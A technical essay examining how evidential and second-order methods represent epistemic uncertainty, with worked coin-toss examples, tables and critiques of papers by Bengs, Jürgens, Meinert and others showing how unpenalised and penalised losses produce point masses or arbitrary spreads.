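Hoarau then split CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "truck or not". Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which switches off connections instead of units, had errors of 0.01 or less on every task, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for the random forest. Bayesian logistic regression came second to last among these methods, and Hoarau attributes this to its linear decision boundaries. But its poor average comes from the truck task, where its error is 0.24. On the other nine tasks, its error rounds to 0.00.

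Other definitions do constrain the spread. For example, *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses one that requires the reported variance itself to be calibrated.

### Ten heads in ten tosses

Suppose the true probability is still 0.7, but all ten tosses land heads. This happens about 3% of the time.

| Standard | Seven heads in ten | Ten heads in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief, uniform prior | Mean 0.667, standard deviation 0.131 | Mean 0.917, standard deviation 0.077 |
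| A1 and A2 | Standard deviations of 0.097, 0.131 and 0.169 all allowed | Standard deviations of 0.043, 0.077 and 0.124 all allowed |
| Reference distribution | Mean 0.7, standard deviation 0.145 | Mean 0.7, standard deviation 0.145 |
| Epistemic calibration, evenly spread biases | Mean 0.667, any spread | Mean 0.917, any spread |

The values for A1 and A2 come from counting each toss as two tosses, one toss or half a toss. The last row applies to the factory whose coins have evenly spread biases, because you can't tell from a single coin whether a report is calibrated.

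Ben now gives only a 2% probability to the coin's bias being 0.7 or lower. He is overconfident relative to the reference distribution, since his spread is only about half as wide. But his report describes his belief exactly. He has been unlucky, and someone who started from a uniform prior ought to become more certain after ten heads in a row.

Ben can't avoid the conflict by estimating the reference distribution from his own tosses. If he treats the observed 100% as the true probability, every simulated data set also contains ten heads, and the estimated spread is zero.

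For a single coin, more data removes most of the disagreement. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Ben's standard deviation and the reference distribution's are both 0.0145. A network doesn't see that many outcomes for any one photograph, so the choice of standard still matters.

The standards divide differently for someone who is certain that the coin is fair and so reports a point mass at ½ however it lands. This report states her honest belief and matches the reference distribution of a model that always predicts ½. But it violates A1 and A2, and it fails calibration if her coins land heads 70% of the time.

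### Whether epistemic uncertainty has a true value

Bengs and colleagues hold that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth, because it isn't a property of the data or the process that generates them. It also depends on what the learner assumes. If a dealer tells Ben that his coin is either fair or two-headed, the first tail proves that it is fair, so Ben has no epistemic uncertainty after seeing seven heads in ten tosses. Without the dealer's information, the same tosses left him with 0.131. Hüllermeier (2024), in *On the Challenge of Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, makes the same point by contrasting a linear model with a more flexible one. He accepts that there is no ground truth, but asks whether a somewhat more objective representation is possible.

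Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in a separate paper also called *Position*, define epistemic uncertainty as the expected deviation of the prediction from the true distribution. Under this definition, it has a definite value once the data source and training procedure are fixed, and that value includes both bias (systematic error) and spread across training sets. When the true probability is 0.7, the model that always predicts ½ has an error of 0.2 but zero spread, so measuring spread alone would assign it no epistemic uncertainty. The model that predicts the observed frequency has a smaller typical error, 0.145, which is all spread because the model has no bias.

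Jiménez and colleagues found the same problem in a deep ensemble trained on artificial data. In one region, the true function was hard to learn and there was almost no noise. Regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, kept the networks from recovering the function there. The ensemble reported low epistemic uncertainty in that region and far too much aleatoric uncertainty, because it treated its systematic error as noise. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a complete report is unattainable, since a second-order model can't observe the truth.

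So the two camps are closer than they sound. One denies that a ground truth exists for the learner's state of knowledge, and the other defines a ground truth for the learner's error that no learner can compute. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, put both quantities into one formula. They take the loss of the true probability and average it over outcomes drawn from the model's own beliefs. For squared error, Beta(8, 4) and a true probability of 0.7, this average is

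0.0011 + 0.0171 + 0.2051 = 0.2233.

The first term is the squared gap between Ben's mean and the truth, and nobody can compute it without knowing the 0.7. The second is the variance of Beta(8, 4), and the third is the average of θ(1 − θ) under the same distribution. Alamri and colleagues identify the second with epistemic uncertainty and the third with aleatoric uncertainty, and both can be computed from Ben's belief alone. With log loss in place of squared error, the epistemic term becomes mutual information. On this view, the epistemic term follows from the choice of model and loss, and it does not measure how wrong the belief is.

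Parts of an uncertainty report can be tested even if epistemic uncertainty is relative to a prior and a model class. A stated prior and model, together with the data, determine the posterior, so on small problems one can compare an approximation such as dropout with the exact answer. Young offers a statistical test of a different claim, that more data of the same kind cannot reduce the uncertainty about a given input. The test rejects this claim if the measured epistemic uncertainty falls significantly as such data are added. In two control settings with known answers, it rejected the claim in none of the ten runs where the claim was true and in all ten where it was false.

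Researchers can also test whether uncertainty estimates help with a decision. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) proposes first naming the action the estimate will inform, then checking how well the estimate identifies regret, the avoidable part of the error on a particular input. On CIFAR-10H, which consists of CIFAR-10's test photographs with labels from many people, the best method differed across the usual tasks for judging epistemic uncertainty. A method that flags strange photographs well may therefore be poor at identifying which predictions more knowledge would improve.

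## Training without a penalty gives false certainty or arbitrary spread

After seven heads in ten tosses, Ben applies Bayes' rule and reports Beta(8, 4). Evidential training instead searches for the distribution with the lowest loss on the observed labels. Without a penalty, that distribution is very different from Ben's, and the outer and inner losses fail in different ways.

### Ten tosses under both losses

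To look at the spread alone, fix the mean at the observed frequency of 0.7. The candidates are then Beta(0.7c, 0.3c), where c is the concentration. Seven of the ten tosses incur the loss for heads and three the loss for tails, so the average outer log loss is

0.7 × [ψ(c) − ψ(0.7c)] + 0.3 × [ψ(c) − ψ(0.3c)].

For Beta(7, 3), the bracketed terms are 0.379 and 1.329, which gives 0.664. The inner log loss depends only on the mean, so it is the same for every c.

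| Report | Concentration | Standard deviation | Outer log loss | Inner log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 0.324 | 1.3276 | 0.6109 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 10 | 0.138 | 0.6640 | 0.6109 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 100 | 0.046 | 0.6159 | 0.6109 |
| Beta(700, 300) | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.6114 | 0.6109 |
| Point mass at 0.7 | infinite | 0 | 0.6109 | 0.6109 |

The outer loss keeps falling as the report narrows, and for large c it exceeds 0.6109 by about 1/(2c). The best report is therefore the point mass that the Betas approach as c grows. Ben's Beta(8, 4) has an outer loss of 0.6549, so he would score better by claiming to know the coin's bias exactly.

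With the Brier score, the average outer loss of each of these reports is 0.21 plus the report's variance. The point mass has zero variance, so its loss is 0.21, and any wider report has a higher loss.

### Why the best report is a point mass

Bengs and colleagues (2022) prove this for every convex first-order loss, and for second-order distributions of any shape. Take any Q with mean m.

1. For each toss, Jensen's inequality says that the average loss over Q is at least the loss of m.
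2. Adding up the tosses, the total outer loss of Q is at least the total ordinary loss of m.
3. That total is at least the total ordinary loss of the best single probability, which is 0.7 here.
4. A point mass at 0.7 has exactly this loss, because there is nothing to average over.

So no Q can have a lower loss than the point mass. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly convex, so the first inequality is strict whenever Q has any spread, and no other Q can tie with the point mass. The reported uncertainty is zero from the first toss onwards and can never fall, which violates condition A1.

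An even shorter argument doesn't need convexity. The total outer loss of Q is the average, over θ drawn from Q, of the total ordinary loss of θ. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so no Q can do better than one that puts all its probability on the best θ. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on inferring relevance from users' clicks, gives the result in this form.

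If the loss isn't convex, the point mass can land on a probability that the data rule out. Suppose the loss is the square root of |p − y|, which is concave. After seven heads in ten flips, the best report is a point mass at 1, even though the three tails make a probability of 1 impossible. Its average loss is 0.30, against 0.63 for a point mass at 0.7. Bengs and colleagues point out this behaviour for concave losses in general.

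They also compare the outer loss with a familiar mistake in scoring ordinary forecasts. Scoring a forecaster by drawing an outcome from her forecast and checking whether it matches what happened amounts to using the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The outer loss does the same with probabilities drawn from Q instead of outcomes drawn from a forecast.

### Ten tosses or ten thousand

Seven thousand heads in 10,000 tosses would give the same table. The total outer loss of every report would be 1,000 times larger, so their ranking would not change. The minimum depends on the frequency of heads, not on the number of tosses.

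Bengs and colleagues cite a result that the Bayesian posterior minimises the total outer log loss plus the KL divergence from Q to the prior. The divergence is added only once, however many tosses there are, so it matters a lot with ten labels and very little with 10,000. This is why Ben's distribution starts wide and narrows gradually. Without the divergence, the number of tosses would not affect which Q minimises the loss.

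They checked the result numerically with the outer Brier score, searching for the best report among mixtures of two Dirichlets. They used a fair coin and a coin with a 5% chance of heads, with samples of 10 to 100,000 tosses and ten runs at each size. To measure the spread of a report, they divided the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins and computed the report's entropy over the bins. Without a penalty, the best report had an entropy of 0.000 at every sample size for both coins, compared with 9.967 for a uniform report.

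### From a coin to a network

Jürgens and colleagues extend the theorem to a network that uses a single set of weights to make predictions for many inputs, usually with one label each. If the first-order loss is convex and the network is flexible enough to approximate any assignment of second-order distributions to inputs, then outputting a point mass for every training input minimises the outer loss.

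The reason is that any network's loss on a training photograph is an average over first-order distributions, weighted by its Q for that photograph. At least one of those distributions has a loss no higher than the average, so replacing Q with a point mass on it doesn't raise the loss. Doing this for every training photograph doesn't raise the total loss either, and a flexible enough network can match the new predictions as closely as one likes.

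Jürgens and colleagues use Jensen's inequality instead, but one step of their proof works only for class labels. That step equates the average of several first-order distributions with the first-order distribution that has the average parameters. The two are equal for class probabilities, but an average of normal distributions is generally not normal. The replacement argument doesn't use this step, so the conclusion still holds for regression and counts.

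If no two photographs are alike and the network can memorise every label, the lowest outer log loss is zero. The network reaches it by placing each point mass in the corner of the simplex that belongs to the observed label, so its predictions would show no uncertainty of either kind on the training data. The theorem doesn't restrict the output for other inputs, where the spread depends on how the network extrapolates.

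Training never reaches a point mass, since that would require infinite parameter values. In a regression simulation, Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points for up to 10,000 passes through the data. With the unpenalised outer loss, ν kept growing, so the variance of μ kept shrinking, but the distribution of σ² had not collapsed by the end of training. A network stopped partway will therefore show some width, which depends on when training stopped. The click-model paper accepts the point-mass result and treats evidential learning as a heuristic, in which early stopping and an entropy penalty together prevent the collapse.

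### Inner losses leave the spread open

The last column of the table shows the other problem. Every report with a mean of 0.7 has the same inner loss, including Beta(0.07, 0.03), under which the coin almost certainly has two heads or two tails. Minimising the inner loss finds the right mean but doesn't constrain the concentration, which depends on the starting weights and the optimiser.

Jürgens and colleagues check, for each of three families, whether two different settings of the second-order parameters can give the same average prediction. If they can, both settings have the same inner loss.

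| Second-order family | First-order distribution | Average prediction | Are the parameters unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | Class probabilities | Class probabilities | No |
| Normal-inverse-gamma | Normal | Student-t | No |
| Gamma | Poisson | Negative binomial | Yes |

The Dirichlet has the same redundancy as a softmax network, and adding a constant to every logit changes only its concentration. In ordinary logistic regression, statisticians remove the redundancy by fixing the weights of one class. Jürgens and colleagues note that this doesn't help here, because it would set the epistemic uncertainty by convention. For the same coin data, setting the parameter for tails to 1 gives Beta(2.33, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.22, while setting the parameter for heads to 1 gives Beta(1, 0.43), with a standard deviation of 0.29.

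### Unique parameters can still be wrong

Counts look more promising. If the number of calls in an hour is Poisson and its rate has a Gamma distribution with shape α and rate parameter β, the average prediction is a negative binomial distribution. Each pair (α, β) gives a different distribution, so enough data will determine both parameters.

However, Jürgens and colleagues explain that the loss selects the Gamma that gives the best negative binomial fit, which is not guaranteed to be close to the reference distribution. Suppose the calls really do follow a negative binomial with a mean of 10 and a variance of 30. The best fit is then α = 5 and β = 0.5, a Gamma with a standard deviation of 4.5 calls. The standard deviation is still 4.5 after 10,000 hours of data from the same source. An ordinary Poisson model retrained on fresh samples of that size would produce rates with a standard deviation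 of only √(30/10,000), or about 0.05.

If the calls are Poisson, the variance equals the mean and the best-fitting Gamma approaches a point mass. So the fitted width measures how much more the counts vary than Poisson counts with the same mean would. This excess variation is a property of the calls and doesn't depend on how many hours anyone has observed.

### Three regression reports with the same loss

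A network that predicts a normal-inverse-gamma distribution has four outputs, but the resulting Student-t prediction has only three parameters. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a physics paper, notes this mismatch and concludes that the likelihood alone can't determine the outputs. β and ν enter the loss only through β(1 + 1/ν), so training on the likelihood can't determine them separately.

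Take α = 3 and any value of γ, and keep β(1 + 1/ν) equal to 2:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance, β/(α − 1) | Epistemic variance, β/((α − 1)ν) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.818 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

All three rows give the same Student-t distribution, with six degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 2/3, so they have the same loss for every possible temperature. Yet nearly all of the variance is due to ignorance in the first row and to noise in the last. More labels won't distinguish the rows, because each new label has the same likelihood under all three.

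A separate measurement of the noise would show which row is correct. If the noise variance is known to be 0.5, for example, only the middle row fits. *PEEL* (Wang, 2026) applies this idea to CT scans. Wang trains a network on the Student-t loss alone, freezes it, and simulates repeated scans of the same object to see how much the reconstructed image varies. Wang then trains a second output to predict this variance from one scan, and β and ν follow by algebra.

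On 30 simulated test objects at five radiation doses, the predicted variances had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.95 with those from 400 repeated scans. Wang ran the experiment once and had no true value to check the epistemic part against. The method also assumes that the variation of the reconstruction across repeated scans is the same as the noise variance in the model, and the Student-t loss can't test that.

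*ELECTRIC* (2026), another CT paper, sketches a different repair. The network would output the size n, mean and scatter of an imaginary data set, and Bayes' rule would turn these into the four parameters. Because n feeds into both ν and α, the parameters become unique once one fixes a prior. But this repair would have the same problem as the Gamma. Minimizing the inner loss would set n by the thickness of the Student-t's tails, so normally distributed noise would push n towards infinity however few real observations there were.

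### Why deep evidential regression seemed to work

Deep evidential regression uses this inner loss, so its epistemic variance should be arbitrary. In practice, it tends to be high where training data are scarce. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) set out to explain why in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*.

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), the preprint that introduced the method, presents its penalty, |y − γ| × (α + 2ν), as necessary for penalising wrong evidence. Meinert and colleagues show that the penalty doesn't supply the missing information. Lowering ν while adjusting β to keep the Student-t the same shrinks the penalty whatever the data are. With an error of 2, the unweighted penalty falls from 46 in the bottom row of the table to 6.4 in the top row. Training can keep reducing the penalty this way until ν reaches zero, where all the variance counts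 as epistemic, even with a million data points.

So a fully trained network would output the opposite of what the unpenalised outer loss produces, and the useful results come from networks that are not fully trained.

Meinert and colleagues tracked training on the original test problem. They drew 1,000 points from y = x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, for x between −4 and 4, and trained 50 networks from different random starts for 500 passes through the data. The networks predicted high epistemic uncertainty outside the training range, as in the original paper.

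The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν drops further where the fit is slow to improve. Most of the drop happens in the first few passes, while the errors are large. After that, the interaction of ν, β and α in the width of the Student-t slows the descent. By the time the width is right, the errors are small and ν hardly moves. The epistemic variance therefore roughly reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. Meinert and colleagues conclude that only relative differences in it are meaningful.

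The slowdown is essential. When they added a similar penalty to other losses, with ν appearing only in the penalty, the optimiser drove ν to nearly zero almost immediately, even with a very small penalty weight.

The aleatoric estimate was also wrong. Its standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, when the true value was 3 everywhere. But the width of the Student-t,

w = √(β(1 + ν)/(αν)),

was close to 3. Meinert and colleagues therefore propose w as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic one. In the three-row example, w is 0.82 in every row, while 1/√ν is 3.16, 1 and 0.32. The new aleatoric measure is something the loss can determine. The new epistemic measure still isn't.

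Noise that varies across inputs also distorts the epistemic estimate, because noisy labels produce large errors, and large errors push ν down. Meinert and colleagues tested this with a function that is zero except for a very narrow spike, adding noise whose variance was 100 times higher to the right of the spike's centre than to the left. With the original penalty, the epistemic estimate included some of this noise and was lopsided. Dividing the error by the width and replacing the Student-t with a normal distribution made the estimate symmetric, although results varied more between random starts.

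Their last experiment used the original paper's demonstration task, estimating the distance to each point in a photograph of a room, with over 27,000 training images. The original epistemic estimate was almost the same as w, the width of the overall prediction. The proposed 1/√ν was less useful for finding large errors. They then trained a network that predicted only a mean and a variance for each pixel, with no second-order distribution. As training went on, its predicted standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating the indoor images from unfamiliar ones. They speculate that a network raises its noise estimate wherever it fits badly, so when the real noise is low, a large noise estimate suggests a poor model.

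This weakens the case for the method considerably, since a simpler network seems to provide much of the same signal. Meinert and colleagues still see a use for it where a high score only means handing the case to a person and its exact value doesn't matter, but they say they couldn't fix the underlying problem. *ELECTRIC* similarly uses the four outputs as working quantities, judged by their calibration, their correlation with errors and the quality of the final image.

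## Training with a penalty makes the spread follow the setting

The outer loss alone drives Q to a point mass, so designers add a penalty on narrow distributions. The usual penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the predicted Q to a fixed prior Q₀, where the designer chooses λ > 0. If Q₀ is uniform, the divergence equals minus the entropy of Q plus a constant, so penalising divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, but evidential methods apply the penalty once per label instead of once per data set, which produces a very different Q.

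### The Bayesian version

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, wanted to update beliefs using a loss function when nobody has a full probability model of the data. They score a candidate belief Q by the sum

(total loss on the data, averaged over Q) + KL(Q, Q₀).

The loss term favours beliefs that fit the data, and the divergence keeps Q near the prior. They chose the KL divergence to make updating coherent, meaning that someone who sees two tosses one after the other should end up with the same belief as someone who sees both at once. They prove that this requires the KL divergence.

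Let ℓ(θ) be the total loss of θ on the data, and let Q* be the distribution whose density is proportional to Q₀(θ) × exp(−ℓ(θ)). Rearranging the logarithms turns the sum above into KL(Q, Q*) plus a term that doesn't depend on Q, so the best belief is Q*.

With log loss, exp(−ℓ(θ)) is the probability of the data at θ, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. For seven heads in ten tosses and a uniform prior, the lowest sum therefore belongs to Ben's Beta(8, 4):

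| Report | Total outer log loss | KL to uniform | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Beta(8, 4) | 6.55 | 0.64 | 7.19 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 6.16 | 1.67 | 7.83 |
| Point mass at 0.7 | 6.11 | infinite | infinite |

Other losses work too, but their scale then matters. With the squared error (p − y)², the best belief after the same ten tosses is a normal curve centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.22, cut off at 0 and 1. Summing the squared error over both sides of the coin doubles the loss, which doesn't affect the best first-order forecast but halves the variance of this curve. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore stresses that one has to calibrate the weight on the loss against the prior. Calibrating this weight is the legitimate use of λ.

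*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that the result is a Bayesian belief only with log loss. With any other loss, it is better understood as a randomised decision rule, a procedure for drawing predictions. Bengs and colleagues (2022) similarly suspect that such a loss makes the learner express uncertainty about the best prediction rather than about the true probabilities.

### One penalty per label

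The sum of Bissiri and colleagues contains a single divergence for the whole data set. Evidential methods average over N training examples and give each example its own divergence:

(1/N) × Σₙ [outer loss of Qₙ on label yₙ + λ × KL(Qₙ, Q₀)].

For a coin, every Qₙ is the same Q. The average of N identical penalties is one penalty, so the expression reduces to the average outer loss plus λ × KL(Q, Q₀). Let fₖ be the observed frequency of outcome k. With log loss, the average loss of θ is −Σ fₖ log θₖ. Dividing everything by λ gives the same form as before, with fₖ/λ in place of the counts. For a uniform prior, the best report is therefore a Dirichlet with parameters

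αₖ = 1 + fₖ/λ.

Bayes' rule would give 1 + N × fₖ, where N is the number of tosses. The penalized result matches this if λ = 1/N, but with a fixed λ it doesn't depend on N.

| Data | Bayesian posterior | Standard deviation | Report at λ = 0.1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 toss | Beta(2, 1) | 0.236 | Beta(11, 1) | 0.077 |
| 7 heads in 10 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 |
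| 700 heads in 1,000 | Beta(701, 301) | 0.014 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 |
| 5,000 heads in 10,000 | Beta(5001, 5001) | 0.005 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.139 |

At λ = 0.1, the penalised loss gives every data set the weight of ten tosses, whatever its actual size. That is ten times too much weight for a single toss and only 1% of the correct weight for 1,000 tosses.

Reported uncertainty can rise as the data accumulate. The concentration is always K + 1/λ, which is 12 for a coin at λ = 0.1, so the variance depends only on the mean and is largest when the mean is ½. Small samples often have lopsided frequencies, which move the mean away from ½ and make the reported distribution narrower. For a fair coin, the standard deviation is 0.077 after one toss, averages 0.108 after two, and approaches 0.139 as the tosses continue.

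The reverse-divergence loss of Malinin and Gales with β = 100 corresponds to λ = 0.01. For evenly split labels, the formula then gives 1 + 0.5/0.01 = 51 for each class, which is the narrow Beta(51, 51) described earlier. Its width is the same whether it is based on ten images or ten thousand.

Bengs and colleagues explain the behaviour in terms of incentives. If a coin is fair, drawing predictions from a wide Q gives only a slightly higher loss than always predicting ½, so narrowing Q lowers the loss by less than it raises the penalty. Even a learner who knows for certain that the coin is fair does best at λ = 1/4 by reporting Beta(3, 3), which has a standard deviation of 0.19. They suggest reading a flat report here as "knowing the prediction does not matter".

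### Rare and common photographs

Setting λ to 1/N fixes the loss for one coin, but not for a network. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 photographs of one kind and ten of another, and each group is labelled 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". A network flexible enough to treat the groups separately minimises the penalised log loss by reporting the same distribution for both. At λ = 0.1 that distribution is Beta(8, 4), which suits the group of ten but reflects only a small part of the evidence from the group of 1,000. At λ = 1/1,010, both groups get a concentration of 1,012, as if all the labels were evidence about each photograph.

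Each input would need its own λ, equal to one over the number of labels relevant to it. But if the designers knew that number, they could compute the spread directly, without training a network to predict it. Bengs and colleagues consider making λ fall as the sample grows, but object that someone outside the learner would then control its uncertainty.

Scores based on the total pseudo-count are affected most, because this total is the same for every training input at the minimum of the loss. *Posterior Network* ties the pseudo-counts to an estimated density, so it can still give the two groups different spreads, but that difference comes from the architecture and the loss works against it. A Bayesian neural network avoids the problem because its prior is on the weights and enters the objective only once, however many photographs there are.

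The formula covers log loss with a plain KL or entropy penalty. Sensoy and colleagues instead use the Brier score and don't penalise evidence for the observed label. If a photograph's label is unambiguous, their loss keeps falling as that evidence grows, so the penalty doesn't prevent collapse to a point mass.

Adding the plain penalty to an inner loss produces the opposite error. The inner loss depends only on the mean, so for a coin with 50% heads the uniform distribution minimises both the loss and the penalty. After 10,000 tosses, Anna would have to report Beta(1, 1), the same as someone who had never seen the coin. For 70% heads and a very small λ, the best Beta is about Beta(1.96, 0.84), with a standard deviation of 0.23, regardless of the number of tosses. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as choosing among the minimisers of the inner loss. For Dirichlets, this description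 is exact when the uniform distribution has the right mean. Otherwise, the penalty also pulls the mean towards equal probabilities.

### Two theorems with a gap between them

Bengs and colleagues prove two negative results about the penalised outer loss, without assuming that Q is a Dirichlet.

**Theorem 2** shows that when λ is too large, the best report stays away from the point mass at the true θ even with unlimited data, which violates condition A2. The theorem assumes that the first-order loss is strictly proper and that, near θ, its expected value rises at most in proportion to the distance from θ. If Q is spread over this neighbourhood, its expected loss exceeds that of the point mass by at most the proportionality constant times the largest distance from θ. When λ times the entropy of Q is greater than this bound, the entropy reward outweighs the extra loss.

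**Theorem 3** covers values of λ that are too small. For a strictly convex loss, any Q with some spread has a higher expected loss than a point mass at its mean. The ratio of this excess loss to the entropy of Q has an infimum over all such Q. If λ is no larger than this infimum, the entropy reward never exceeds the excess loss. The best report is then a point mass at every sample size, which violates condition A1.

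The theorems leave open whether some λ between the two ranges could work. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge this and say that sharper bounds could bring the ranges closer together.

For log loss, the closed-form minimiser shows that no fixed λ satisfies both A1 and A2. With any fixed positive λ and a coin that sometimes lands on each side, the report approaches Beta(1 + θ/λ, 1 + (1 − θ)/λ) as the tosses accumulate. This isn't a point mass, so A2 fails. If variance measures the uncertainty, A1 fails too, because the average variance rises with every toss. At λ = 0, the report is a point mass from the start, so the two conditions don't both hold there either.

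The argument against A2 also applies to the Brier score, because the limiting density under that score is proportional to exp(−expected loss/λ), which is positive on the whole interval. Bengs and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it strengthens their case beyond what their theorems establish.

Theorem 3, however, covers no positive λ for these losses. If Q is split evenly between two probabilities a distance d apart, its excess squared error is d²/4, which approaches zero as d shrinks, but its entropy stays at log 2, or 0.693. The infimum in the theorem is therefore zero. The proof also gives a point mass an entropy of zero, which is correct for a distribution over a finite list of values. On a continuous interval, though, the KL divergence from a point mass to the uniform distribution is infinite, so any positive λ rules the point mass out. A tiny λ instead gives a very narrow report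 of fixed width. With log loss, λ = 0.00001 and 70% heads, the standard deviation is 0.0014 at every sample size.

### The simulation fits a different penalty

The numerical search that found zero spread without a penalty also covered values of λ from 0.00001 to 10. Bengs and colleagues conclude that, as their theorems predict, a small λ gives a point mass and a large λ leaves the report far from a point mass even with huge samples. I don't think the numbers support the conclusion about large λ.

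For the fair coin at λ = 0.1, the reported entropy falls from 7.382 bits at ten tosses to 1.575 at 100,000. Applying the penalty once per toss would not produce this fall. With the Brier score, the best report would then be a normal curve with variance λ/2 = 0.05, cut off at 0 and 1. Its entropy over the 1,000 bins would stay at about 9.71 bits at every sample size, close to the maximum of 9.967.

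A single penalty for the whole data set would give a variance of λ/(2N), which depends only on the ratio N/λ. The entropy in bits is then about log₂(4,133 × the standard deviation), as long as the curve is wider than a bin and narrow enough not to reach the ends of the interval. These values match the published ones closely:

| N/λ | Settings for the fair coin | Published entropies | Entropy with a single penalty |
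|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | λ = 1, N = 100; λ = 10, N = 1,000 | 8.189; 8.190 | 8.191 |
| 1,000 | λ = 0.1, N = 100; λ = 10, N = 10,000 | 6.530; 6.530 | 6.530 |
| 10,000 | λ = 0.1, N = 1,000; λ = 10, N = 100,000 | 4.869; 4.870 | 4.869 |

Some other entries are noisier. For example, at λ = 1 and N = 1,000, the published average is 6.430, with a standard deviation of 0.316 across runs. But the pattern holds for λ of 0.1 or more, and it suggests that the simulation added the penalty once per data set, although the paper's formulas add it once per label. If so, the simulated spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and satisfies A2, as in the Bayesian version, so the simulation doesn't illustrate Theorem 2.

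The results for λ = 0.00001 fit neither penalty, because the published entropy is 0.000 at every sample size. With a single penalty for the whole sample, the entropy at ten tosses should be about 1.575, the published value for λ = 0.1 and 100,000 tosses, since N/λ is one million in both cases. With one penalty per toss, it would be about 3.2 at every sample size. Optimisation may have worked poorly for such narrow distributions, but whatever the cause, these zeros are weak evidence for Theorem 3.

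Bengs and colleagues also observe that the two coins get nearly the same spread. With λ = 0.1 and 100 tosses, the entropy is 6.530 for the fair coin and 6.350 for the coin with a 5% chance of heads. The similarity comes from the Brier score, which gives a curve of the same width wherever its centre is, apart from the cut-off at the ends. With log loss and a single penalty at the same λ, the standard deviation would be 0.016 after 50 heads in 100 tosses and 0.007 after 5 in 100. Bengs and colleagues instead attribute the similarity to the arbitrary influence of λ.

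### A budget for certainty

Jürgens and colleagues treat the penalty as a constraint. Minimising the loss plus λ times the summed divergences gives the same solution as minimising the loss alone while keeping that sum below some limit t, which they call an epistemic "uncertainty budget". The divergence is large when Q is narrow, so the budget limits certainty, despite its name. A smaller λ corresponds to a larger t, which allows narrower reports.

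Narrower reports lower an outer loss, so the network uses the whole budget. How it divides the budget depends on the labels. At λ = 0.1 with two classes, a kind of photograph that is always labelled "cat" gets Beta(11, 1), which uses 1.49 of the budget, and a kind whose labels split evenly gets Beta(6, 6), which uses 0.56. Neither amount depends on how many labels the network has seen for that kind of photograph.

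They prove in Theorem 3.4 that, for any data source, the predicted distribution differs from the reference distribution for some λ and some input. This is a weak claim, because one bad setting is enough to make it true, and the unpenalised outer loss already provides one. The theorem doesn't rule out a λ that works for every input.

For the outer log loss, the closed form shows that no single λ can match the reference spread for both groups in the two-group example. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.7 in both groups and an ordinary network predicts each group's observed frequency, the reference distributions have standard deviations of 0.145 for the group of ten photographs and 0.0145 for the group of 1,000. But a single λ gives both groups roughly the same spread.

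### A loss from possibility theory

Researchers have proposed many changes to Sensoy's method. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, list variants that add a penalty based on Fisher information, relax some training constraints, incorporate data density, or replace the Dirichlet with a more flexible family. They argue that none of these variants derives its loss from a principled account of epistemic uncertainty, and they try to provide one using possibility theory.

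A possibility function gives each hypothesis a plausibility between 0 and 1, and the most plausible hypothesis gets 1. The values don't have to add up to 1, so giving every hypothesis a plausibility of 1 represents total ignorance. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ, and we have no prior information about θ. The plausibility of a value of θ is then the probability of the data under that value, divided by the highest probability of the data under any value. A fair coin has a plausibility of 0.44 after seven heads in ten tosses, and 0.0003 after 70 heads in 100.

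Ni and colleagues apply this to a network as follows.

1. A setting of the weights is plausible to the extent that its training loss is close to the lowest possible loss.
2. For a given photograph, the plausibility of a prediction p is that of the most plausible weights that output p.
3. A second-order network outputs parameters αₖ. They define a function of p proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^αₖ, scaled so that its peak is 1.
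4. Training looks for the p at which this function most exceeds the plausibility from step 2, and lowers the function there.

Nobody can compute step 2 for a large network, so the paper assumes that the network has enough capacity to change its prediction for one training photograph without affecting the others. The rest of the data then cancels out. For a photograph labelled "cat", the target plausibility of p becomes p_cat, the same as for a single toss. The paper checks this approximation empirically and notes that identical inputs with conflicting labels would require adding the labels' losses together.

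I think this assumption gives up what the derivation was meant to provide. The plausibility in step 2 can depend on how many similar photographs the network has seen, but the simplified target can't. For each label y, the resulting loss is equivalent to

h(α₀) − h(α_y), where h(x) = x log x − (x − 1) log(x − 1),

and α₀ is the sum of the parameters. For large x, h(x) is close to log x + 1, so the loss approaches log α₀ − log α_y, the ordinary log loss. For 70% heads and parameters in the ratio 7 to 3, it exceeds 0.6109 by about 1/(2α₀), just as the outer log loss does. More evidence always helps, with no limit.

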